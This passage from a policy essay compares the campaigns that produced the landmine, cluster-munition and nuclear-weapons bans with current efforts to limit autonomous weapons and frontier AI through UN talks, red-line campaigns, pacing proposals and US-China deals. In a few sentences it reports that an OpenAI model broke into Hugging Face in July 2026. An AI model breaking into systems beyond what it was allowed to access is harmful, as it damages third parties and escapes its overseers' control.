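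Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) finds no confirmed use of the weapon by any party to the ban since 2008. Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* reports the campaign's count that 42 members have destroyed all their declared stocks, 1.49 million munitions in total. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of them members, all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* adds that the campaign found new production in nine countries, and that Russia has long said the weapon is lawful and the harm comes from improper use. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that it has since signed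 a three-year contract with the United States. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, where neither army is bound by the ban.

Nuclear weapons were the hardest case. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, borrowed the landmine campaign's emphasis on victims and its willingness to proceed without the states that objected. The resulting treaty, adopted in July 2017 and in force since January 2021, bars parties from making, possessing, hosting or threatening to use nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026. The treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges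 nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, published by WPXI. The parties were still discussing how to verify disarmament, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

Melissa Parke, who leads the campaign, told reporters that the conference had nevertheless influenced the nuclear powers. She cited a British inquiry, opened the week before, into the treatment of servicemen at the country's nuclear tests, and a French law that widened compensation for test victims. Both measures matter to the people affected, but they concern tests carried out decades ago. The president of the UN General Assembly told the conference that more than 12,000 warheads remain and that the total is expected to grow, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). The landmine campaign's method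 can evidently produce a treaty even on nuclear weapons, but how much the treaty accomplishes depends a good deal on whether its members own the weapons it bans.

### Six exits in two years

Until 2025 no state had left the landmine or the cluster munition treaty. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munition treaty took effect in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June that they were leaving the landmine treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so all five had left by late February 2026.

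All five states lie on or near Russia's borders. They cited the "security situation in our region" (Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026) and pointed to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Lithuania had given much the same reason for leaving the cluster munition treaty. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from Polish manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028 (The National, *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*, 2026).

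Ukraine could not leave in this way, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) finds that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used mines in breach of it.

The other members had few means of responding. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that at their meeting in December 2025 they expressed "regret" at the withdrawals and rejected Ukraine's suspension. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered the meeting's text too weak, while some delegations sympathised with the departing states. An opinion article on 19FortyFive, a defence website, calls both treaties relics that handicap responsible armies. Garbino and Anctil Avoine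 reply in *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* that the landmine treaty has achieved remarkable humanitarian and security gains even without the major powers, and they call the departures folly.

Recruitment has continued. Lebanon joined the landmine treaty during a conflict, bringing it to 162 parties, and Timor-Leste signed a declaration of intent to join the cluster munition treaty in September 2026. But the five departures weakened the landmine treaty more than the loss of five typical members would have, because these members had the most reason to expect that they would one day want mines.

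### Whether the bans change anyone's conduct

Bower, in *Norms without the great powers*, argues that the landmine treaty created a new social standard that changed the conduct of both members and powerful outsiders. If so, a government can suffer for using mines even if it never agreed to give them up. The main example is the United States, which had not used antipersonnel mines since 1991, apart from a single incident in Afghanistan, and had not manufactured them since 1997, according to CNA's *The work of the mine ban treaty is unfinished* (2024). Writing about 2013, Casey-Maslen, a specialist in the law of weapons, judged that stigma had kept China and the United States from using their large stockpiles, and that even Russia seemed to have stopped laying mines in Chechnya. The campaign itself claims, in ICBL's *Treaty in Detail*, that most states outside the treaty comply with it in practice.

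Sceptics reply that a state that has never used mines gives up almost nothing by signing, and later complies because it still doesn't want them. High compliance among members could then be entirely the result of who chose to join. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) used a monetary treaty to argue that researchers have to account for why states joined before they can credit a treaty with what states did next. Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues (2011) studied the same problem for landmines and found that selection was crucial. The Peace Science Digest, summarising the version they published in 2018, explains that earlier non-use may account for both a government's signature and its compliance, in which case signing had no effect of its own. Rebel groups that signed a pledge against mines, however, did seem to use them less as a result.

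*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) replied to von Stein that a treaty can attract willing states and still restrain them after they join. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty support this. The sceptics' account explains rather well which states left, since the five that did were those for which the commitment had become burdensome, but it doesn't explain why Poland and Finland now have to manufacture their mines. Members of the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and a state that has destroyed its stockpile has none to return to if it changes its mind. Finland gave notice in 2025 and will begin production in 2028.

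The American case is weaker evidence for Bower's argument than it first appears. Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* says that American transfers of mines to Ukraine in 2024 broke a 32-year moratorium on exports, so the moratorium must date from about 1992. The United States had therefore stopped exporting mines, and had largely stopped using them, about five years before the treaty. The treaty may have prolonged this restraint, but it can't have started it. Campaigners may have helped bring about the export moratorium, since they launched their campaign at about the same time.

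The previous administration's limits on mines were also easy to undo. In December 2025, Abramson reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled them by memorandum and let commanders decide where to use certain banned mines. Since the United States had never joined the treaty, he didn't have to notify anyone or wait six months, as a withdrawing member would. *Landmine Monitor* for 2026 lists the United States as a possible user of mines. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* quotes evidence of antivehicle mines dropped in Iran in March 2026, but the treaty doesn't forbid those, so American use of banned mines remains a suspicion.

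The landmine treaty probably restrained its members, and stigma probably had some effect on countries outside it while they felt little need for mines. Stigma would be a poor basis for restraining the United States and China on AI, because both badly want it.

### The conditions for success, applied to frontier AI

Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, compared campaigns from landmines to nuclear weapons and concluded that the main factors in success are uncertainty among policymakers, an issue that campaigners can reframe, significant resources and strategic partnerships. A campaign on AI could plausibly have all of these. Governments are still forming their views on frontier models, and campaigners can present the models as a danger to the public as easily as a source of growth. The AI capabilities to be banned present a greater difficulty.

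Antipersonnel mines had fairly low military value. Collins observes that the ban required armies to adjust their arsenals without necessarily disrupting their doctrines, and that resistance was strongest where it did disrupt them, as in Korea. Frontier AI is close to the opposite, because the American government regards a lead in it as a national asset and the systems also have enormous commercial value. A narrow rule would have a better chance. Hardly any government wants its companies to sell a product that helps amateurs make pathogens, so armies would lose very little from a ban on that, provided that drafters could separate the forbidden ability from the rest of a useful model. Advanced cyber capability would be harder to ban, because armed forces and intelligence agencies want it for themselves.

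Mines also had visible victims. Survivors came to the conferences, and the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, shortly before the Oslo talks brought the cause huge press attention. The worst harms feared from AI have not happened. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the victim was a company, and it is difficult to build a humanitarian campaign around an attack on a company. Governments sometimes act before there are many victims, as they did with blinding lasers, but anyone can imagine being blinded, and the states that agreed to that ban gave up very little. Maslen and Herby asked in 1998 whether civilian deaths must reach appalling levels before governments regulate each new weapon. For a danger such as an engineered pandemic, waiting for victims would defeat the purpose of a ban, so AI campaigners have to persuade people with forecasts, which opponents can dispute.

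The landmine ban was easier to accept because armies had substitutes. They could keep their antivehicle mines, even those fitted with devices that explode when someone tampers with them. Many users of AI also have substitutes. For example, a hospital that wants software to read scans doesn't need a model that can break into hardened computer networks. But a government that wants the most capable model because its rival may have one can't substitute a weaker model. Landmines didn't pose this problem because a minefield is about as useful against an enemy without mines as against one with many.

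The last condition was that many states could achieve something without the great powers, and here the comparison is least favourable to AI. Dozens of countries had mines in their own depots and soil. Thirty-two parties have now cleared all their known minefields, and Croatia, which finished in March 2026, is safer regardless of what the United States does. If a hundred governments without frontier developers banned dangerous models, no existing project would stop, and their citizens would be just as exposed to a model trained abroad. A broad AI treaty would therefore initially be closer to the nuclear ban than to the landmine ban, except that some countries without frontier developers supply equipment or markets that those developers need. Canada and its partners could leave the CCW in 1996 because they could do much of what they wanted by themselves, whereas states that left a deadlocked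 AI negotiation would be continuing without the two governments whose companies they most needed to restrain.

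## How far the campaigns on AI have got

The campaign against landmines won a treaty five years after it began. Human Rights Watch helped found both that campaign and Stop Killer Robots, which launched in 2013 to seek a ban on autonomous weapons and has so far obtained a promise of more talks. Newer campaigns, most of them little more than a year old, want limits on AI models themselves. By early December 2026, none of these AI campaigns had persuaded the United States or China to accept a binding international limit on what AI companies may build.

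### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without anyone having to approve the strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone that a remote pilot aims and fires is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

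Stop Killer Robots had grown to more than 250 organisations in 70 countries by 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The campaign wants binding rules to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict all other autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General, the Pope and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also want binding rules.

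The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a forum that works by consensus. It has banned blinding lasers but failed to ban mines. After eight years of talks, a review conference in December 2021 failed to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible. The United States had proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal attracted little support. Governments settled for ten days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures. In November 2023 they agreed to spend up to twenty more days, over two years, formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

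Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Each autumn since 2023, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons, and the full Assembly has voted on the same text in December. The results below show votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | Committee | Full Assembly | What the resolution requested or provided for |
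|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal consultations in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the "elements", with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | Negotiation of an instrument |

The committee figures for 2023 come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly's own records, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024 and 2025), confirm the two most recent December votes. The 2026 count is Stop Killer Robots' own, from *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and the ICRC uses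 the same number.

Support for the General Assembly resolutions has hardly changed in four years, and most governments have kept voting for them even though they now ask for much more. That is a real achievement for the campaign, but the totals overstate it, because the resolutions are not binding and a government can vote for one while resisting what it is meant to lead to. The United States was not among the five states that opposed the resolution or the eight that abstained in the 2023 committee vote. A year later, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), it was the most notable of the few states whose vigorous opposition kept a mandate to negotiate out of the text.

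### The Geneva conference of November 2026

On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. This gave diplomats a basis for negotiation at the CCW's next review conference, which opened on 16 November. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* includes the criticisms that the agreed elements did not require a weapon's behaviour to be traceable, predictable or reliable, and that they left out the use of AI to choose targets, as the Israeli army has used it in Gaza.

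The text is based on a two-tier approach. As the German foreign ministry describes it, states would ban fully autonomous weapons that are entirely beyond human control and regulate weapons with some autonomous functions. Armies should find the ban fairly easy to accept, since few commanders want a weapon they can't control at all. Most of the practical effect would come from the regulations and from where the drafters draw the line between banned and regulated weapons.

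Campaigners asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the convention. Human Rights Watch (2026) had set out this request the week before. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. At the end of 2021, Human Rights Watch had counted 40 states calling for new law. Both counts come from campaigners, but Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also puts support at around 100.

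The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States wanted the next stage of talks to last five years, HeadTopics reports. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings and kept the conference from its regular review of the convention's existing protocols, including those on mines and blinding lasers. Delegates spent hours of the last night debating a few words. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

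The talks finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. A News reports that a group of government experts now has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Governments will then decide, again by consensus, so any of the three opponents can still block a binding text in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding agreement remains possible. The Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

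The history of the mandates supports both the diplomat and the critics. Governments were elaborating "possible measures" in 2022, then formulating "elements of an instrument", and they are now elaborating the instrument itself. Each mandate has brought them closer to a treaty. But each time, the military powers have refused to agree that the result will be law, which is the only concession that would commit them to anything.

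The consensus rule lets a determined opponent block the final text, further talks, a timetable or even the choice of a verb. States that want a treaty therefore accept a weaker text to win the opponent's consent at each step. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) puts the convention's membership at 128. If all 98 supporters are members, they make up more than three quarters of it and would easily have won a vote under the two-thirds rule of the Oslo landmine conference. However, Oslo gave a vote only to governments already committed to a ban.

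Supporters of a treaty could still leave the current talks. Human Rights Watch proposed an independent process in 2021, and Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to be ready for one. A treaty negotiated that way would lack the United States, Russia and Israel at first, but the current talks effectively lack them too. The better argument for staying is that some supporters might not follow. Germany, for instance, told the German news site heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol that could command consensus, but did not rule out supporting some other mandate. Those who left would also lose a forum where Russian and American officials have to explain their positions, though that may not be worth much after so many years.

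Delay also helps the opponents, because armies may come to depend on these weapons, as they never did on blinding lasers. Activists told WAMC that armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widely used. Two more years of war and military investment could change that, and a government that has organised its forces around a weapon will be much harder to persuade to give it up.

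A treaty on frontier models could turn out differently, because armies would give up far less under a narrow ban on AI help with pathogens than under a ban on autonomous weapons. But Stop Killer Robots had several advantages that the newer campaigns lack: an existing convention to work through, a long-standing body of humanitarian law to appeal to, and a danger that people could fear without a technical explanation.

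### The Global Call and its deadline

The Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Three research and advocacy organisations ran it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. The signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines and make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

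More than 200 prominent people signed at first, and by July 2026 the campaign listed over 300 people and more than 90 organisations. The individuals include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, as well as several senior Chinese academics, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Z.ai, a Chinese company that develops large language models, signed as an organisation, but none of the leading American developers did. The former presidents and prime ministers who signed lend the campaign prestige, but they can no longer commit their governments.

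With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on any such red lines, let alone on how to enforce them, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. It was extremely ambitious, since even the landmine treaty took about as long to reach signature as this deadline allowed, and its drafters knew from the start which weapon they were banning.

The Global Call's organisers offer examples of red lines, such as keeping AI away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but they endorse none in particular and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made it easier for people who disagree about AI to sign, but it also made the campaign easy for governments to ignore, because they had no text to accept or refuse. Nobody followed Ressa's speech with a draft treaty like the early one Austria wrote for landmines.

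The American government responded within days, when Michael Kratsios of the White House told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later, at a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the American representative again opposed global governance of AI, while China urged restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian report. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, suggested that certain major powers wanted to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. President Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else, and intended to stay ahead.

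China's support for restrictions has some value to campaigners, but it has not been tested. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed the states calling for new law on autonomous weapons and noted that China wanted to prohibit only their use, which would leave its armed forces free to develop them. China then abstained in the 2023 committee vote. It risks little by urging limits at the Security Council while the United States is certain to refuse them. Offering to let outsiders inspect Chinese developers would be a much larger step.

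### What the UN did vote for

The General Assembly took up one of the Global Call's examples in December 2025. In a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, it demanded that humans keep control and oversight of those systems. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), 118 states voted for the resolution, nine voted against it and 44 abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not.

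This result is odd because an American president had affirmed nearly the same principle with Xi Jinping thirteen months earlier. The nuclear powers may have disliked the resolution's reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, or the idea of other states making demands about their arsenals. Either way, a government may accept a red line in a bilateral statement but refuse it from a multilateral body. The United States and Russia also voted against a milder resolution the same day, which only arranged informal exchanges on military AI and passed by 167 to 5.

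On 4 December 2026, WPXI reported, the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons repeated the demand for human control, but no nuclear-armed state took part.

Outside military affairs, many governments worry more about being left without AI than about what it can do. In November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI and development, co-authored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The draft calls for wider access to AI in developing countries, warns against a few companies and states monopolising it, and expressly excludes military uses. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions according to CNews and 47 according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which also reports objections from the United States and the European Union.

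That resolution does not limit any AI model, and in one respect it works against campaigners who want such limits. A country that suspects rich countries of monopolising AI may see a ban on advanced models as another way to do so, much as some governments have long seen the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. Campaigners cannot assume that the 163 states that voted for talks on autonomous weapons would also vote to restrict AI capabilities. They would first have to offer many of those states something, probably access to safer systems.

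### Prohibition or pacing

In October 2025, a month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that, unlike the Global Call, names its target. The institute is an American non-profit whose president, the physicist Max Tegmark, has also campaigned for rules on autonomous weapons. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and people from opposing political sides, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who served under Obama and Biden.

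ControlAI, founded by Andrea Miotti, whose 2023 draft treaty would cap training compute, briefs members of parliament one at a time and asks them to publicly support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 British parliamentarians had done so by December 2025. That is a lot for a small organisation, but they are a small minority of the two Houses, and signing a statement is much easier than voting against one's party.

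Some legislators have gone further than signing statements. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced an AI bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026, and in the United States Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have put forward a proposal. Both are initiatives of individual legislators, and in Britain few bills become law without help from the government, which controls most of the Commons' time. In the United States, a bill needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Trump has been consistently hostile to international regulation. A national law could still matter a good deal, because states that ratify a treaty would need one to apply it to their companies.

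Some people inside the industry have called instead for pacing, which would let development continue, but no faster than safeguards can keep up. In July 2026 staff at AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. OpenAI's call for evolving limits on superintelligence, reported at the start of December, is similar.

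The two demands differ most over what happens when nobody is sure whether development is safe. The superintelligence statement would require developers to stop until scientists and the public are satisfied, while most versions of pacing let them continue unless someone, at present usually the developer, finds a reason to wait. Supporters of prohibition can cite OpenAI's release of Astra, which went ahead after the company judged its own safeguards adequate. If that counts as pacing, pacing doesn't prevent anyone from reaching a dangerous capability and may only change when they reach it.

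Amodei's version makes any slowdown depend on the US lead over China. Qian expects that Washington will never feel sure of that lead, in which case the slowdown would never happen. Chinese officials also have little reason to help preserve a lead that the other side describes as a condition for slowing down.

Advocates of pacing have good objections to a prohibition. The statement does not specify who would declare a scientific consensus, how broad that consensus must be, or how anyone would measure public buy-in. Superintelligence is hard to define, and developers would reach it by improving models that companies already sell, so a government would have to decide which improvements to forbid. A prohibition observed only in the United States might also let developers elsewhere take the lead. And a company can adopt a slower schedule this month, while a global prohibition requires the consent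 of governments that have so far refused to discuss one.

Pacing is easier than stopping for one company to do alone, but it may well be harder for two governments to put into a binding agreement. Two rivals that agree to stop at a fixed point only need to check that neither goes past it. If they agree to proceed at a safe speed, they have to keep measuring each other's progress and keep agreeing on what speed is safe, which would mean sharing more information about their best models indefinitely.

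A treaty could also combine the demands by prohibiting a few capabilities outright and requiring agreed safeguards before developers approach certain others. Pachocki signed the Global Call and works for a company that now wants evolving limits, so at least some people in the industry seem to see no contradiction. There would probably still be disagreement about which capabilities to prohibit and which to allow with safeguards.

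### Incidents, polls and support from the industry

In 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's findings about Astra gave campaigners new evidence and made the danger of advanced cyber capability much harder to dismiss as speculation. They may also have made it easier for Trump and Xi to agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents, though diplomats had begun discussing AI before the break-in. The channel is a sensible response to an accident, but neither government offered to restrict the capability that caused the break-in.

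Polling favours the campaigns, with some qualifications. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published alongside its superintelligence statement, 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute had an obvious interest in the answer, and few respondents can have thought much about the question before. More importantly, a poll like this measures whether people agree with a restriction when a pollster describes it, but not whether they would vote against a politician who opposed it, or what they would think after an opponent told them that China would carry on regardless.

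Support from the industry is newer and harder to interpret. When the people who build a technology ask for limits on it, legislators can no longer assume that only outsiders who don't understand it want regulation. But executives who ask for limits would also like to write them, and a leading company may benefit from rules that hold back its competitors. General calls for pacing don't pass the best test of a company's support, which is whether it backs a rule that it can't later revise and that an independent body enforces.

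Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to remove two red lines from their contract, which barred the use of Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded by calling for red lines on military AI, and Senator Adam Schiff proposed a bill to write Anthropic's into law. Both restrictions are among the Global Call's examples of red lines, but they covered only certain uses of one supplier's models. If the department found even these unacceptable, it is unlikely to welcome a treaty that forbade the underlying capability to every supplier and to the department itself.

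## Who has to join, and what would bring them in

Unlike a country that clears its minefields, a country that gives up a dangerous AI capability is still exposed to what other countries do, so it matters a great deal who stays out. A holdout is a state outside an agreement that has the restricted capability or could get it, and one holdout is sometimes enough to undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

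How much damage a developer outside the agreement can do depends on the capability. Each additional developer of a hacking model adds to the danger, so an agreement covering most of them would still help. Biological weapons are different because an amateur needs only one model that will help make them. Superintelligence is the extreme case. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. They don't think an agreement on superintelligence could survive even one such failure.

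### How long a partial pause would last

In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Evidence from 2026 supports the six-month figure reasonably well. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a gap of three to six months that might grow to nine. The US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere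 in Asia, and American developers had tightened their defences against distillation (training one model on the output of another).

Other figures from the same autumn seem to contradict this. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported an October analysis in which the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on a set of tests and Anthropic's scored 83.4. A few weeks later, Tom's Hardware cited a different index on which the best Chinese model had 47 points and the best American one 65, a gap of 28 per cent. Neither percentage shows how long the Chinese models would need to catch up. Rankings also change quickly. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September.

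Even when the followers' lag is measured in months, it equals the time gained only if they keep up their speed after the leader stops. mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter article from August 2026, questions whether they would. If Chinese developers progress mainly by distilling American models, American companies could slow everyone down by slowing their own releases, without a treaty. The article calls this speculation. Three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation in September, but several leading Chinese laboratories deny that it explains their progress. Even if it does, slowing releases would not restrict unreleased models, such as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

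The six months is the time a follower would need to reach today's frontier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much longer anyone would need to reach superintelligence. The date is easier to estimate for a narrower capability. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September 2026 that Astra had Critical cyber capability. A Chinese developer that trailed by Epoch's average would have it around April 2027, and Epoch's full range runs from January to November 2027. It could well be later, since Chinese models have recently disappointed in cybersecurity in particular. Still, negotiators who wanted to restrict that capability while only American companies had it would probably have months rather than years.

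The estimate of a couple of years for everyone else is less reliable. A developer in a third country can start by downloading a model whose weights have been published. In the first months of 2026, the best of these trailed the best closed models by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI. To go further, the developer would need chips. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of them. Most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, but Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement, warns that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. A third country's lag could shrink considerably while the United States and China were still negotiating.

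### Starting with many states

Campaigners who want to start with a broad group of states can argue that the United States and China may never be ready to join. Willing governments could agree on definitions, write the treaty and set up a body to test models, so that a text would be ready if an accident changed minds in either country. Their involvement could also make the rules look less like a scheme by two powers to keep AI for themselves, which worries many of the developing countries whose votes campaigners want.

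States without frontier developers also control things those developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that goes into them. The European Union could close a large and rich market to models that exceeded an agreed limit. Countries in Asia and the Gulf host data centres that foreign developers rent.

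Recent events suggest that data centres abroad are a source of leverage. After the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese organisations in Asia, the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed its planned releases, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tom's Hardware. But Washington cut off the supply, and the host countries were left with unused computing capacity. A host government that cut off supply on its own initiative would be giving up income to restrain a company it had no dispute with.

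Using this leverage against the United States would be harder still. ASML's machines contain American components, which gives Washington a say in where they go. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all depend on American military protection. A European ban on selling a model would cost its developer revenue, but the developer could keep training models for American customers and the US military. Suppliers have largely used up their strongest leverage against China, since Chinese companies already can't buy the most advanced chips or the machines to make them. Middle powers could make a frontier programme slower and more expensive, but they seem unlikely to stop one in either country.

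### Starting with the United States and China

The case for starting with the two leaders is that only their restraint would change the danger much, and that two governments can agree faster than a hundred. Barnett adds that each could bring in its own allies. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued before the September summit that control of AI needs time more than it needs semiconductors, energy or capital, and that the two countries could help create that time. The NPT is a good precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, at the height of their rivalry, and nearly every country eventually joined.

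Scher and colleagues describe how such an agreement might grow in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that, and would test them between themselves before turning them into a multilateral agreement. The dialogue and incident channel of autumn 2026 include some elements of the early stages, but neither government has said it intends to continue to the later ones.

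The United States and China would also be in charge of the finished agreement. An Executive Council, initially consisting only of these two countries, would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of the technical body for a four-year term. It would act by consensus, so either member could block any new decision, and either could veto what the technical body did. The council could add members and invite other parties to its discussions. Other parties could recommend amendments to the agreement, but the council could ignore their recommendations, and any amendment its members agreed on would take effect without the other parties' approval.

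This arrangement would be quick, and the two governments would probably insist on something like it. Scher and colleagues liken the council to the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members. It's hard to imagine India or France accepting rules that two other countries could rewrite. The authors expect powerful states to join only if it suits their interests, and leave council seats to be negotiated. Each added seat would also add a veto, like the one that has held up the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

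Starting with only the United States and China may not remain an option. Barnett points out that agreement would become harder if more countries developed frontier AI, or if fewer of them were clearly aligned with either Washington or Beijing. This is a reason for the two to start soon, if they are willing. Until they are, other governments can do useful preparation, as long as they recognize that a treaty among themselves would not limit frontier AI.

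### When the treaty would begin to bind

A treaty normally specifies how many states, or which ones, must ratify it before it binds anyone. Negotiators can use this entry-into-force condition to reassure a government that it won't have to restrain itself while its rival remains free, but if the condition is never met, the treaty never takes effect.

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | What happened |
|---|---|---|
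| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Still not in force after thirty years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states | In force in April 1997, with the United States and China joining days before |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | At least 11 parties with two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 | In force in January 1989, and eventually universal |
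| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Any 50 states | In force in January 2021 without any nuclear-armed state |
| NPT, 1968 | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | In force in March 1970 |

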